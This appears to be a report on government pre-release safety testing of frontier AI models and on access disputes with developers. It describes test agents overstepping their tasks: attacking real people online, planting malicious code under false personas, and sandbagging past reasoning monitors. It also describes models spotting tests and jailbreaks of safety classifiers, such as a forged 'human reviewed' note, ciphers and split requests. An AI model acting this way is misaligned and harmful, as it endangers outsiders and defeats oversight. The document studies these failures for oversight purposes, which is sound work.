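Both companies also shared information about their safeguards. Anthropic gave testers its documentation of known vulnerabilities and live scores from its classifiers, the filters that flag suspicious conversations. Testers who can watch the score fall know at once which changes to a prompt are working. This saves them a lot of time but makes their successes harder to interpret. OpenAI pointed out that real attackers would not have these advantages, so a jailbreak that AISI found with them might be very difficult for anyone else to find.

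RUSI's matrix has no separate rating for models with reduced safeguards. Brundage and colleagues class them as "outside-the-box" access, along with source code and training data. That seems right, because anyone who stole a tester's password would get a model that refuses very little, even though the tester may use the same kind of interface as a customer.

The model can also cause trouble during the test. In summer 2026, AISI ran cyber tests with internet access and with the developer's cyber safeguards off. Ticong (2026) reports in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* that one agent tried to slip malicious code into an outside open-source project and invented false personas to win over its maintainer. The maintainer rejected the code, and investigators found no real-world harm. But a developer has to consider that its model might damage an outsider's computer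 while another organisation is testing it.

Deeper access includes the model's full written reasoning, often called the chain of thought, which Hurel and colleagues put at the grey-box level. Many models work through a problem in writing before they answer, but developers may show outsiders only a summary. The full version can help a tester judge whether a model reached a dangerous answer through understanding or luck, and whether it recognised that it was in a test. It is useful evidence but not a complete record of how the model reached its answer. The title of a paper on which AISI and Google DeepMind collaborated describes the chance to monitor it as "fragile". For the developer, the risk is again distillation, because full reasoning is better material for training a copycat model than answers alone.

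In 2025 OpenAI gave AISI the reasoning of its safety monitors, the internal models that check conversations for misuse. This helped testers understand why a monitor had missed an attack. Seeing the reasoning of the model under test would instead help explain why that model gave a harmful answer.

A tester who fine-tunes a model trains it further on new examples. This can bring out abilities that prompts alone miss, and it can show how easily someone could train the refusals away. Testing how easily refusals can be removed matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can fine-tune, and for closed models that might be stolen. Changing a model's internals has the worst ratings in RUSI's matrix because an attacker could insert a hidden backdoor or remove the safety training. However, that row of the matrix covers both fine-tuning and direct editing of the weights. A tester who fine-tunes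 a separate copy on the developer's own servers cannot alter the version that customers use and does not need to hold the weights. Hurel and colleagues recommend sandboxed fine-tuning, which isolates the work in this way.

The deepest access is to the model's weights and the patterns of activity inside it as it runs. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (2025) lists the techniques this makes possible, including interpretability, which tries to work out what the internal patterns represent, and gradient analysis, which measures how small changes would affect the output. A tester might find signs that a model was hiding an ability it never showed in its answers. Hurel and colleagues think this level of access probably gives the most accurate assessments of risk.

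This is also the level of access at which a developer could permanently lose control of a model, since anyone who copies the weights can keep using it. In February 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and the full weights were soon on BitTorrent, a public file-sharing network. Developers have been cautious since. Brundage and colleagues describe outside access to internals as "currently highly limited". When OpenAI and Anthropic described their work with the institutes in September 2025, neither mentioned providing fine-tuning access or weights.

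Having testers work at the developer's offices might be safest, but *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* calls on-site testing "preferred but currently unfeasible". Another option is a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer that runs only code both sides have approved. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) describes a trial of one involving AISI, Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that builds privacy software. Anthropic supplied a model, and AISI supplied code and a set of biology questions. The enclave hid the model from AISI and the questions from Anthropic, and it produced certificates proving that only the agreed code had run. The evaluation itself took less than two hours.

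The trial showed that neither side has to trust the other with its secrets. It did not let AISI see the model's internals, but in principle the two sides could approve code that inspects them and reports only the conclusions. The method still has to work for the largest models. CAISI has since begun its own research with OpenMined, according to NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations*.

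Classified testing raises a similar problem because a classified network cannot normally connect to a company's ordinary servers. Either the weights go to a government-approved computer or the company runs an isolated copy. NIST did not say in its announcement of the 2026 agreements which of these CAISI uses.

### Why developers agree

Developers get expert testing that they would struggle to arrange themselves. AISI gave OpenAI more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports during their 2025 collaboration, and Anthropic restructured one of its defences after government testers got round it. Even good security researchers at one company may not learn what a team learns by attacking several developers' safeguards.

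Governments also have knowledge that companies cannot buy. Microsoft wrote that tests for national security risks depend on expertise "uniquely held" by the institutes and the agencies they work with. Nuclear weapons are the clearest case, because much of what a filter should block is classified and a company's staff may not be allowed to know it. Anthropic's *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership* describes a classifier for nuclear misuse that the company built with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency responsible for American nuclear weapons. The classifier already runs on Claude's traffic.

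Testing can also help a company's reputation. OpenAI listed "accountability and trust" among the benefits of outside testing, and Microsoft made much the same point. A company that wants to sell AI to hospitals and banks benefits from being able to tell them that government experts examined it. That gives the company a reason to welcome testing, though not necessarily publication of the results.

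The Google DeepMind memorandum provides that taking part will neither help nor harm the company in competitions for government contracts. But in the same document Google DeepMind and Google Cloud say they will explore a "Gemini for Government" offer for British departments, and the memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI also combine security research with plans for AI in public services. DSIT later chose Anthropic to help build an assistant for GOV.UK, the government's website, and the company described the project as building on its 2025 memorandum. None of this shows that giving AISI access won any company a contract, but a company that refused AISI would be refusing part of a government that is also a customer.

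A developer that cooperates on testing can still come into conflict with the US government. In March 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to loosen its model's restrictions on autonomous weapons, according to Tom's Hardware. Anthropic had long been a testing partner of CAISI, and the two renegotiated their testing agreement while two lawsuits over the dispute were still open.

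The prospect of legislation is probably the strongest incentive, though the evidence is mostly timing. The first American agreements came as California's legislators were about to vote on a broad AI bill (The Star, *OpenAI, Anthropic sign deals with US govt for AI research and testing*, 2024). CAISI announced the May 2026 agreements a day after reports that the White House was considering compulsory review of new models. The companies must have started negotiating well before those reports, so the reports cannot have caused the agreements, but compulsion had been a possibility for much longer.

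Some developers also want to influence the laws that will apply to them. In *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, OpenAI argued for a single national regime in which the federal government leads the testing of the most advanced systems and CAISI becomes stronger. A record of successful voluntary tests supports that argument. Companies could find one expert federal tester more convenient than different rules in many states.

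### How a developer can refuse or delay

All three published British memoranda are voluntary and not legally binding, and none contains a penalty. CAISI also lacked permanent legal standing as of May 2026, when Tom's Hardware reported that bills to give it that standing had not passed. A company that declines to share a model may displease officials, but it breaks no publicly known enforceable term.

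Anthropic did decline in September 2026, when it released Claude Mythos 5.1 to selected American organisations without letting AISI test it first. Ticong wrote, citing a Financial Times report, that the decision caused concern in the British government. The Cabinet Office responded only that AISI "continues to collaborate closely" with Anthropic and other companies. The limited release does not fully explain the refusal, because Anthropic had also restricted the previous version, Mythos 5, to selected American organisations but still let AISI test it.

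Developers can cite security as a respectable reason to limit access, and sometimes it is a good one. After the incident with the malicious code, Anthropic paused some outside cyber evaluations while it tightened containment and monitoring. An outsider would find it hard to tell whether such a pause was necessary or just convenient. A developer's own government can also obstruct access. The Trump administration asked American companies not to share new models with AISI before release, then reversed the request, The Straits Times reported in October in *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

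A company can delay access more easily than refuse it, because good access takes work. OpenAI had to do "bespoke" engineering to give AISI its in-depth access in 2025. A company in a hurry could skip that work, offer black-box access a few days before release, and still describe itself as cooperating. Only the company knows when the model was ready to share and when it is due for release, so an institute may not realise how much earlier it could have started.

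Secrecy also weakens reputational pressure, since a refusal does a company little harm if nobody hears about it. AISI had not tested Mythos 5.1, and the public learned this only because people familiar with the matter told a newspaper.

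## What happens during a test and what it can change

Once a developer agrees to share a model, an institute has to learn quickly what the model can do, what it does without instruction and how well its safeguards work. Both institutes have explained their methods fairly well but published much less about their timetables.

### From arrival to release

The AI Security Institute (AISI) first decides which models to test. In October 2024, it said it focused on systems likely to match or surpass the best existing ones in general ability. It used the amount of computation in training as a rough guide, but acknowledged that this could miss other risky systems. For instance, a smaller model trained mainly on biology might be dangerous even if it were unimpressive at everything else.

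The testers then choose which risks to examine. In late 2024 they examined hacking, biology and the ability to develop software and AI. By 2026 AISI was also testing whether a model would attack targets outside its task, and how much people could learn about its behaviour from its written reasoning.

NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* describes three testing methods. The simplest is a list of questions, usually with another model marking the answers and a person checking them. In the second, called an agent task, testers give the model a goal and software tools in a virtual environment, and it works until it succeeds or runs out of steps. In the third, a scientist watches the model work and gets a more detailed idea of what it can and cannot do.

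Testers also have to check that a low score reflects the model and not the set-up. A model may fail because its tools broke or it used up its computing budget. AISI warned in July 2026 that low-budget tests can lead developers and policymakers to underestimate a model, according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). AISI added that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive". They can also be slow, which is a problem if the release is only days away.

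Few testers disclose how long they had. The two institutes described their access to o1 only as "limited". The clearest figure comes from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company's report on how it and others tested the model and what they found. Apollo Research, a private organisation that tests models for deception, had three days with Astra, and high-volume access for only two of them. AISI tested the same model in "a limited amount of testing time", but the card doesn't give the number of days.

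After testing, the institute reports to the developer, whose options depend mostly on what the testers found. If they found a hole in a safeguard, the developer can patch it like a software bug and send the new version back for another attempt. A model's skill at hacking can't be patched this way, but the developer can train the model further, add filters, restrict who gets it, or delay the release.

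Some of this becomes public, but the timing varies. AISI released its findings on Claude Mythos six days after Anthropic announced the model, according to The Star. OpenAI included a summary of AISI's work on Astra in the system card on release day, 3 September 2026, and AISI published its own post 25 days later.

### The joint test of o1

The British and American institutes published the results of two joint pre-release tests in late 2024. The first was of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which the AI Security Institute wrote up on 19 November, and the second was of OpenAI's o1. The institutes ran separate tests and compared o1 with four other models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Specialists from the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency helped with the American cyber tests.

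| Test | Institute | o1 | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 public hacking challenges | US | 45% | 35% |
| Hacking challenges at "apprentice" level | UK | 36% | 46% |
| Improving machine-learning models | US | 48% | 49% |
| Software engineering | UK | 50% | 67% |
| General reasoning | UK | 57% | 58% |

The two hacking results point in opposite directions, but the institutes used different challenges, and o1's lead of ten percentage points in the American test amounts to four challenges out of 40. o1 solved three cryptography challenges that no other model had solved. The institutes warned that smaller differences could fall within the margin of error. They concluded that o1 was largely comparable to the other models, apart from its extra ability in cryptography.

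The version they tested also had trouble using tools and formatting its output. The testers adjusted their prompts and added simple ways for it to recover from errors, but they noted that a version better suited to tools might score higher on many of the tests. These faults may explain part of the poor result in software engineering. If so, the test understated what o1 could do once OpenAI fixed them.

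The institutes gave OpenAI their findings before it released o1 on 5 December, and published them on 18 December. AISI kept its biology results private. Neither institute reported that OpenAI changed anything in response, which is unsurprising because they had found that o1 could do little that existing models could not.

### Finding and fixing weak safeguards

The best-documented tests of 2025 were of safeguards, and they led to specific changes. Anthropic gave both institutes early versions of its Constitutional Classifiers, the filters it uses to catch jailbreaks, and they tested several versions before deployment on models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. The testers got past early versions completely by adding a note falsely claiming that a human had reviewed the content, a flaw Anthropic then patched. The testers also disguised harmful requests with ciphers and split them into harmless-looking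 fragments, and Anthropic improved its detection. After a universal jailbreak, the company restructured one of its defences with the aim of addressing the whole class of attack.

Some of these fixes came after a model had been released. Anthropic said the testers found weaknesses both before and after deployment, but did not say when they found each one. When it published its account in September 2025, it was still using one recent jailbreak to improve its defences. The testers had produced that jailbreak with an automated system that starts from a weak attack and gradually strengthens it.

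AISI's work with OpenAI on biological misuse spanned the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July 2025 and GPT-5 in August. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) reports that some of the vulnerabilities AISI reported led to changes in the product, some to changes in how OpenAI enforced its rules, and others to more training for its classifiers. AISI also found settings that let malicious content in or out without alerting the moderation system, and OpenAI made a range of improvements to deal with them.

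By the end of the busiest period of testing, AISI considered the safeguards much stronger. Its testers could still find universal attacks, but only by using sophisticated techniques, and they set off many warnings while developing them. OpenAI would probably notice a criminal doing the same and ban the account. The retests were therefore reasonable evidence that misuse had become harder, but not that it was impossible.

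CAISI examined a different danger in ChatGPT Agent, which can use websites on a person's behalf. It had early access to the system and later tested the released product. CAISI found two security flaws that at first seemed useless to an attacker because other protections blocked their use. But when it combined them with a way to hijack the agent, the attack worked about half the time. An attacker could have controlled the computer the agent was using and impersonated the user on other websites where the user was logged in. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of hearing about them, but did not make clear whether CAISI found them before or after release.

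Most of these details come from the companies, which had an interest in describing a success. Both governments have briefly endorsed the companies' accounts. *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, from the AI Security Institute (AISI), directs readers to the companies' posts, and NIST credited CAISI's work with "concrete security improvements". In its trends report, AISI also found that for some kinds of malicious request, the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart differed 40-fold. That comparison can't separate the effect of government testing from that of the companies' own work.

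### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, one of AISI's tests put outsiders at risk. AISI's *Incident Report* describes the test, which compared two cyber ranges (simulated networks for practising attacks). AISI used seven models in a total of 122 runs. In 10 of them, an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people or organisations.

AISI counted 19 such actions. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. Besides the attempt to slip malicious code into an open-source project, an agent sent messages and files to real people to persuade them to run harmful code. One agent also left public notes offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind. AISI acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance had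 prevented a worse outcome.

The testers had allowed internet access and switched off the cyber filters to measure the most the models could do, but had not told the agents to avoid using the internet in this way or to leave real people alone. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also made the challenge appear to have no solution within the rules. The mistake cannot fully explain the misbehavior, because some agents misbehaved even when they had the instructions they needed to solve the challenge properly.

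The unsanctioned activity began on 25 July, but AISI noticed it only on the morning of 28 July, when its general security monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, an anonymity network. Within an hour of the alert, staff had ended the runs and isolated the machines. They also stopped all related evaluations and disabled internal access to the most capable models. AISI disclosed the incident on 4 August, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

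The AI Security Institute (AISI) said it would build tighter network controls into its cyber ranges and require staff to justify any internet access. It was also introducing monitoring that could block an agent during a run, and extra checks that the intended solution works. It planned to have METR review the incident independently. On 1 October, AISI published an update on the security changes it had made and the work that remained.

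AISI continued some testing in the meantime. It evaluated GPT-6 Astra before the model's September release, using simulations with no connection to the real internet.

### GPT-6 Astra

AISI based its new test on recent supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker plants malicious code in software that other people rely on. It gave Astra hard hacking challenges in which someone seemed to have left internet access on by accident and earlier attempts had failed. Other AI models simulated the results of everything Astra did.

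In 60 of 499 runs, or 12%, Astra went outside its task and carried out malicious actions such as attacks on open-source projects. It invented identities to deceive developers and made legitimate contributions to build trust before writing malicious ones. When AISI rewrote the task to rule out internet access more explicitly, this happened in only 2 of 500 runs. Clear instructions evidently help a lot, but Astra's failures were not simply misunderstandings. In a group of runs that AISI considered more likely to produce the behaviour, the model reasoned about the limits of its task every time and still often broke them.

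The AI Security Institute reported on 28 September that Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than previous OpenAI models. OpenAI, however, described Astra as better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol. In one of the company's tests, which placed a tempting but forbidden target next to very difficult hacking tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the target 55% of the time, and Astra never did.

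Both results could be right, because the targets and settings differed, and OpenAI cautioned that its result of zero was limited evidence about other tasks. But someone who saw only the company's test would have judged the model too favourably. This is probably the best recent example of why a second tester is useful. OpenAI published the figure of 60 in 499 in its system card, but its summary of AISI's findings left out the comparison with earlier models.

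AISI also studied how well people could monitor Astra by reading its reasoning. It measured the length of maths problem that a model can solve half the time without writing out steps. Astra reached 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 for GPT-5.6 Sol, though AISI noted that Astra might have seen some of the problems in training. Astra also followed instructions about how to write its reasoning in 93% of samples, compared with 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Both abilities could help a model do something harmful without showing it in its reasoning. AISI did not manage to test whether Astra could evade monitors during long tasks.

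AISI planned to use summaries of a model's reasoning to watch for trouble during cyber tests, but up to 80% of the summaries were missing in its long simulated runs. After the July incident, such gaps in access affect the safety of the test as well as the quality of the results.

Some of the findings were good. AISI saw no case of Astra sabotaging AI safety research, and the model very rarely refused to help with such research.

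OpenAI released Astra while AISI was still running follow-up experiments on the supply-chain attacks. The company launched a new monitor, based on a system it already used internally, that checks the model's reasoning and actions for misbehaviour and can pause or end a conversation. It did not present the monitor as a response to AISI. Alongside AISI's findings, it described no fix for the attacks.

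### What a short test can miss

AISI ran follow-up experiments to find out how much Astra's behaviour depended on its suspicion that it was in a simulation. The model often considered this possibility and sometimes spotted real errors in the simulation. If it attacked only when it had correctly worked out that nobody could get hurt, the result would be much weaker evidence of what it would do in the real world.

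*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examined the same problem in the model behind most of that incident. The researchers recreated the task in simulation and found that Mythos 5 frequently decided its targets were simulated, for reasons that did not hold up. It had done the same in July, when the targets were real. The model also frequently attacked in situations where, if the researchers asked it directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. They found similar results in other companies' models.

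Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model has written that its surroundings are fake. That seems right, since a model that wrongly believes it is in a simulation can still do real damage.

Good behaviour is harder to interpret, because a model may behave well only because its situation looks like a test. Apollo found that Astra mentioned being under evaluation in 41% of samples at a very high reasoning setting and 51% at the maximum. Because these rates were so high and time was so short, Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way. It is also difficult to hide a test. In April 2026 the AI Security Institute placed an agent in an isolated environment on its own research platform, and the agent identified the institute by name despite the initial countermeasures.

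A model could also hide an ability by deliberately doing badly on a test, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI instructed Astra to do this on questions about dangerous knowledge and to avoid detection. A monitor that read the models' reasoning caught fewer than 11% of Astra's deliberate wrong answers, but nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. The experiment does not show that Astra would sandbag unprompted, but it does make a low score from a model like Astra less reassuring than the same score from its predecessor.

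Scores can also be too high. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A model that finds a shortcut to the answer may get credit for an attack it could not have carried out, so testers also have to check how it reached the answer.

Even an accurate test result applies only to the version tested. Apollo worked with a near-final version of Astra, and AISI tested a pre-release snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025. Developers can keep training a model and adjusting its filters after the testers finish. A late change might fix a problem or introduce one, and the only way to find out is to test again, which testers often don't have time to do.

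### Whether a finding can hold up a release

None of the accounts of these tests describes a release that was delayed or stopped because of a government's findings. This may be partly because a developer that postponed a launch after a private warning would have little incentive to announce it. The institutes also have no power to block a model. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* reports that Narayan has defended Britain's voluntary system but declined to rule out legislation.

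Companies sometimes delay models because of their own findings. OpenAI judged that Astra might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its safety framework, which calls for stronger protections during development as well as before release. *Path to Astra* (2026) says OpenAI delayed parts of the model's development and release over several weeks while it strengthened and tested those protections. The company had also paused some training for two weeks after its agents hacked Hugging Face.

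The company held back some larger training runs for future versions of Astra for longer while it raised their safety and security standards. It restarted a large run on 28 August, but was still holding back some smaller experimental runs on 1 September.

AISI found that Astra went outside its authorised task, and OpenAI released the model anyway. OpenAI set the standard for release and decided whether the model met it.

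An institute's best chance of changing a model is therefore to find a fixable problem early and persuade the developer to act. AISI could not do this with Mythos 5.1 because Anthropic released the model without giving AISI access first. Ticong pointed out that a later review could still uncover problems, but that AISI had missed the chance to influence the safeguards before launch.

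## Whether sharing a model after release keeps the promise

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and gave it to AISI only afterwards. Sixty British parliamentarians later accused the company of breaking the Seoul commitments, and Google replied that it had kept them. Few disputes over late access have left such a detailed public record, but it doesn't show when AISI got the model.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro, step by step

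Google first offered the model on 25 March as Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental. Transformer's *Google breaks its promises* said it was by many accounts the best AI model in the world at the time, and noted that Google's announcement never mentioned safety. TIME reported that within days Google had opened the model to all of its free users, hundreds of millions of people.

Google released the model without a model card. On 2 April a Google DeepMind spokesperson told Fortune that the company had run internal tests before release and that a report was "forthcoming". Nolan and Kahn (2025) wrote in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report* that the spokesperson did not answer questions about whether AISI or its American counterpart had evaluated the model. Google had given AISI earlier Gemini models. On 3 April Tulsee Doshi, the head of product for Gemini, told TechCrunch that the card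 was missing because the release was "experimental", and that Google would publish one when the model went into full production.

| Date in 2025 | Step | Days since previous step | Days since release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 March | Google releases the "experimental" model | – | 0 |
| 16 April | First model card | 22 | 22 |
| 28 April | Longer card, mentioning unnamed outside testers | 12 | 34 |
| 6 May | New preview version, labelled 05-06 | 8 | 42 |
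| 9 May | Card updated to cover both versions | 3 | 45 |
| 5 June | Another preview version, labelled 06-05 | 27 | 72 |
| 17 June | General availability | 12 | 84 |
| 29 August | Open letter; TIME reports that AISI got the model after release | 73 | 157 |

The first card, Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), contained little about safety. It compared the model with Gemini 1.5 Pro on five automated measures, such as how often each model broke Google's rules on harmful text (3.6 percentage points less for 2.5 Pro). It listed tests for dangerous capabilities among the work done before release, but gave no results and said a report on them was coming soon. It mentioned no outside testers. An AI governance expert called the card "meager" and "worrisome" in an article by Kahn and Nolan (2025).

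The 17-page card of 28 April did give results. Google updated it again on 9 May, and a footnote changed the name of the model in the earlier cards from "Preview" to "Experimental (03-25)". So the April cards described the model the public had been using since March, and Google had not been waiting for a finished version before it published them.

The May card also reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached an alert threshold for helping with cyberattacks. Google's safety framework defines "critical capability levels", at which a model could cause severe harm without extra protection, and sets alert thresholds well below them. The model had not reached the critical level, but Google was testing more often and speeding up work on its protections.

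Outside groups tested a preview of the model but not the final version. *Gemini 2.5*, Google's technical report, states that they had black-box access to the 05-06 preview for "a number of weeks". They could turn the safety filters off, but so could ordinary users of the same developer platform. Basu Mallick and Kilpatrick (2025) announced that Google would switch off the 05-06 preview on 19 June, two days after general availability. The programme therefore concentrated on a version that was neither the first one released to the public nor the one that stayed available.

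The timing of those tests is a little unclear. The card dated 28 April, eight days before the date on the 05-06 label, already mentioned outside testers, so some groups may have had an early copy or tested a previous version.

In August Google finally told TIME that the testers included AISI and three private organisations, Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. Google said AISI had received the model only after the release on 25 March. It did not say how long after, or which version AISI received.

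### Which clause, if any, Google broke

Signatories to PauseAI's letter came from several parties and included Des Browne, a former defence secretary, and Beeban Kidron, a peer who campaigns on digital rights. According to Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, the letter called Google's conduct "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public" and made three demands. It called on Google to define deployment as the moment a model becomes publicly accessible, to publish safety reports on a set timetable, and to name the government agencies and other outsiders involved in testing each release, with the exact dates.

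Google DeepMind answered that it was fulfilling its commitments. It said that its development process included safety checks by AISI and others, and that Gemini 2.5 was "no exception". This is accurate if checks on a model already in public use still count as part of its development.

The complaint about AISI attracted the most attention, but the wording of the Seoul commitments supports it least. None of the numbered clauses requires a company to give AISI anything, regardless of which government counts as Google DeepMind's own. The opening paragraph, in AGORA's copy, is slightly stronger because the companies affirm their commitment to current best practices, including "internal and external red-teaming" for severe and novel threats, without the qualifier "as appropriate". But a company can hire a firm to do the external red-teaming, and the paragraph sets no date for it.

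The Downing Street promise of "early or priority access" supports the complaint better. Access after release is not early. It might still count as priority access if AISI got more than ordinary customers had, but Google has not said whether AISI did.

Whether Google met its duty to assess risks before deployment is harder to judge. Google maintained throughout that it had tested the model internally before release. It wrote in the April card that the evaluations took place "prior to release" but left those words out of the May card, though this may only be an edit. In the May card, Google also stated that tests of the previous model, Gemini 2.0, had given it confidence that 2.5 was unlikely to reach a critical level. Google assumes that if one model stays below an alert threshold, no model it builds before the next round of tests will reach the critical level.

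So Google's assessment of the most severe risks before 25 March may have been partly a forecast based on an older model. The commitments do not specify a method, and a forecast is arguably a kind of assessment. The forecast turned out to be correct, since Gemini 2.5 Pro crossed an alert threshold but no critical level. Still, most people would expect a company that promises to assess a model before deploying it to finish testing that model first.

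If Doshi is right that an experimental release is not deployment, Google had no duty to assess the model first, and the question does not arise. The text does not define deployment, so her reading was possible. But she described experimental releases as limited ones for gathering feedback, and Google had already opened this one to everybody. Calling a model experimental does not reduce the risk when hundreds of millions of people can use it. Google's later practice also undermines the defence. It launched Gemini 3 Pro "in preview" that November, yet its safety report judged the model "acceptable for deployment".

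The critics' best argument concerns the last of the eight clauses, which requires companies to explain how outsiders such as governments are involved, if at all. Google did not answer when reporters asked in April. Its technical report then described outside testing in some detail but identified the testers only as "civil society and commercial organizations". If AISI was already testing the model by June, that account was incomplete. Google confirmed AISI's involvement 157 days after release, and only in response to a journalist. Google's only real defence is that the clause has no deadline. But an explanation that arrives after five months and a public letter is not much use to anyone deciding whether to rely on the model. TIME's account of Google's answer also does not mention the American institute, even though the text most plausibly treats the US government as Google's own.

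Google had also promised to report capabilities publicly. Nolan and Kahn cited the promises to do so in the White House commitments and in a voluntary code of conduct that the G7 group of rich democracies agreed to in October 2023. Neither quoted promise includes a deadline for the report.

The critics themselves disagreed about whether Google's late report broke its promise. In an online exchange after the letter, one participant argued that a late report did not clearly break a promise with no deadline. He or she thought Google was more likely to have broken the duty to assess risks before deployment, though that depended on the facts, and that Meta and xAI were doing far worse. Others replied that people naturally take a promise to report a model's capabilities to mean reporting them in time to be useful, and that a company wanting two extra months should have said so when it signed. They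 thought Google had plainly violated the clause on outside involvement, and argued that if AISI had no early access, other outside testers almost certainly had none. The first participant eventually agreed that, on balance, Google had not fully complied.

One argument from that exchange against the letter's demand for a fixed timetable is that safety staff may rush their evaluations if the company must publish on launch day. An extra month might produce better reports, but during that month nobody outside the company could check whether it had done the tests at all, which was the critics' main concern about Gemini.

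### Five questions to ask about a release

"Deployment", "preview" and "external testing" are flexible enough terms that a company and its critics can make opposing claims about the same model and both be right. Five factual questions are harder to evade: which version outsiders tested, who could already use the model by then, who tested it, what access the testers had, and what their findings could still change.

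The table applies them to Gemini 2.5 Pro and two other 2025 releases. The answers on GPT-5 come from *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), a comparison of eight developers by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk.

| Question | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which version? | Mainly the 05-06 preview | A "similar earlier version" of the final model | Early checkpoints and final candidates |
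| Who already had it? | The public had an earlier version | Google's staff, to an unknown extent | Staff across OpenAI |
| Who tested it? | AISI, Apollo Research, Dreadnode, Vaultis | AISI, Apollo Research, Dreadnode, Vaultis and others | Nine organisations, including AISI and CAISI |
| What access? | Black-box, filters optional; AISI's not stated | Not stated | Up to a version with no refusals or filters |
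| In time to change what? | Later versions and filters | The public release | The public release, but not the start of wide internal use |

Google did much better with Gemini 3 Pro. It released the model on 18 November 2025, and Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page gives the same date for the model's card. The gap for its predecessor was 22 days. The launch announcement, Pichai's *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3*, named the three private testers and mentioned "early access" for AISI, without specifying how early. Since Google published the announcement on launch day, AISI must have had the model before the public did, though possibly only by a few days.

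Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), published that month, gives the findings of outside testers without naming them. Those who tested for chemical and biological risks found that the model might save trained users time, but that it gave less trained users minimal help and sometimes hindered them. Those who tested for radiological and nuclear risks rated its potential for misuse as moderate, the second of four grades. Google wrote that the outside findings agreed with its own and informed its decision on whether the model had reached a critical level.

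In Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, one critic complained that nobody could verify any of this without knowing who the testers were, since they could at least confirm the basic facts at launch. That seems a fair criticism of the report, though Google had named several testers in its announcement. Even with both documents, a reader can't tell which organisation tested for which risk.

The outside testers also did not have the final version. Google compared the version they tested with the final one, found no material change in capability and ran limited extra tests on the final one. Outsiders cannot verify that finding, and versions of a model can differ in ways that matter. On Google's hardest set of hacking challenges, the March and May versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro each solved 4 of 12, while the model solved 6 of 12 in the June technical report. The model had not necessarily improved, because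 Google may have allowed more attempts in the later test, but an outside tester would want to examine a difference like this.

Google did what its critics wanted with one part of the launch, the model's enhanced reasoning mode, Deep Think. It gave safety testers access and held back the public release for several weeks to allow for their input. Findings at that stage could still change or delay the product. Google is not obliged to repeat this. Google DeepMind's *Frontier safety* page, which covers framework versions up to April 2026, commits the company to involving external parties only "where required or appropriate".

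OpenAI's record on GPT-5 is strong on four of the five questions. It named its testers, gave at least one of them more than two weeks to test, and gave access to final candidates as well as early checkpoints. Testers could publish independently after release if they ran their tests on the public model. They needed OpenAI's approval to publish anything they learned from the earlier access, and the company had the final say over what went into its system card. METR did publish its full report. The weak point was timing, because the outside tests finished only after OpenAI's staff were widely using the model.

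### What a late test can still change

When a developer runs a model on its own servers, it can still act on the results of a test done after release. It can add a filter overnight, train the model further, restrict who uses it or withdraw it completely. Google switched off the 05-06 preview two days after general availability as a matter of routine. OpenAI took no more than one business day to fix the flaws that CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent.

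Testers who get a model after release have one advantage over those who tested an earlier snapshot, because they can examine the version people are using. A developer that takes outside testing seriously would therefore want tests both before and after release.

But if a model gives someone a workable plan for an attack in its first week, patching the model in the fifth week does not take the plan back. Acting on a bad finding is also harder commercially after launch, because customers have built products on the model and withdrawing it would break them. A finding that would have justified delaying the launch by two weeks may well not seem serious enough to justify that. AISI's findings on Gemini 2.5 Pro, whatever they were, reached Google after it had already given the model to all its free users.

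Testing a model after release achieves much less if the developer has published the weights. The developer can release a safer version, but people who prefer the old one can keep it. Running a very large model takes expensive hardware, so many people will use it through hosting companies. Those companies could add filters or stop offering the model, but this would not affect a determined group with its own computers.

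This matters more as open-weight models approach the frontier. Clark (2026) reported in *Import AI 465* that Kimi K3, a Chinese model with 2.8 trillion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights), usually matches or trails the leading closed models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Clark suspected, however, that it was more brittle than its scores suggested. The newsletter also quotes AISI's warning that defenders have "a short window to prepare" before today's frontier hacking abilities become available without the same safeguards.

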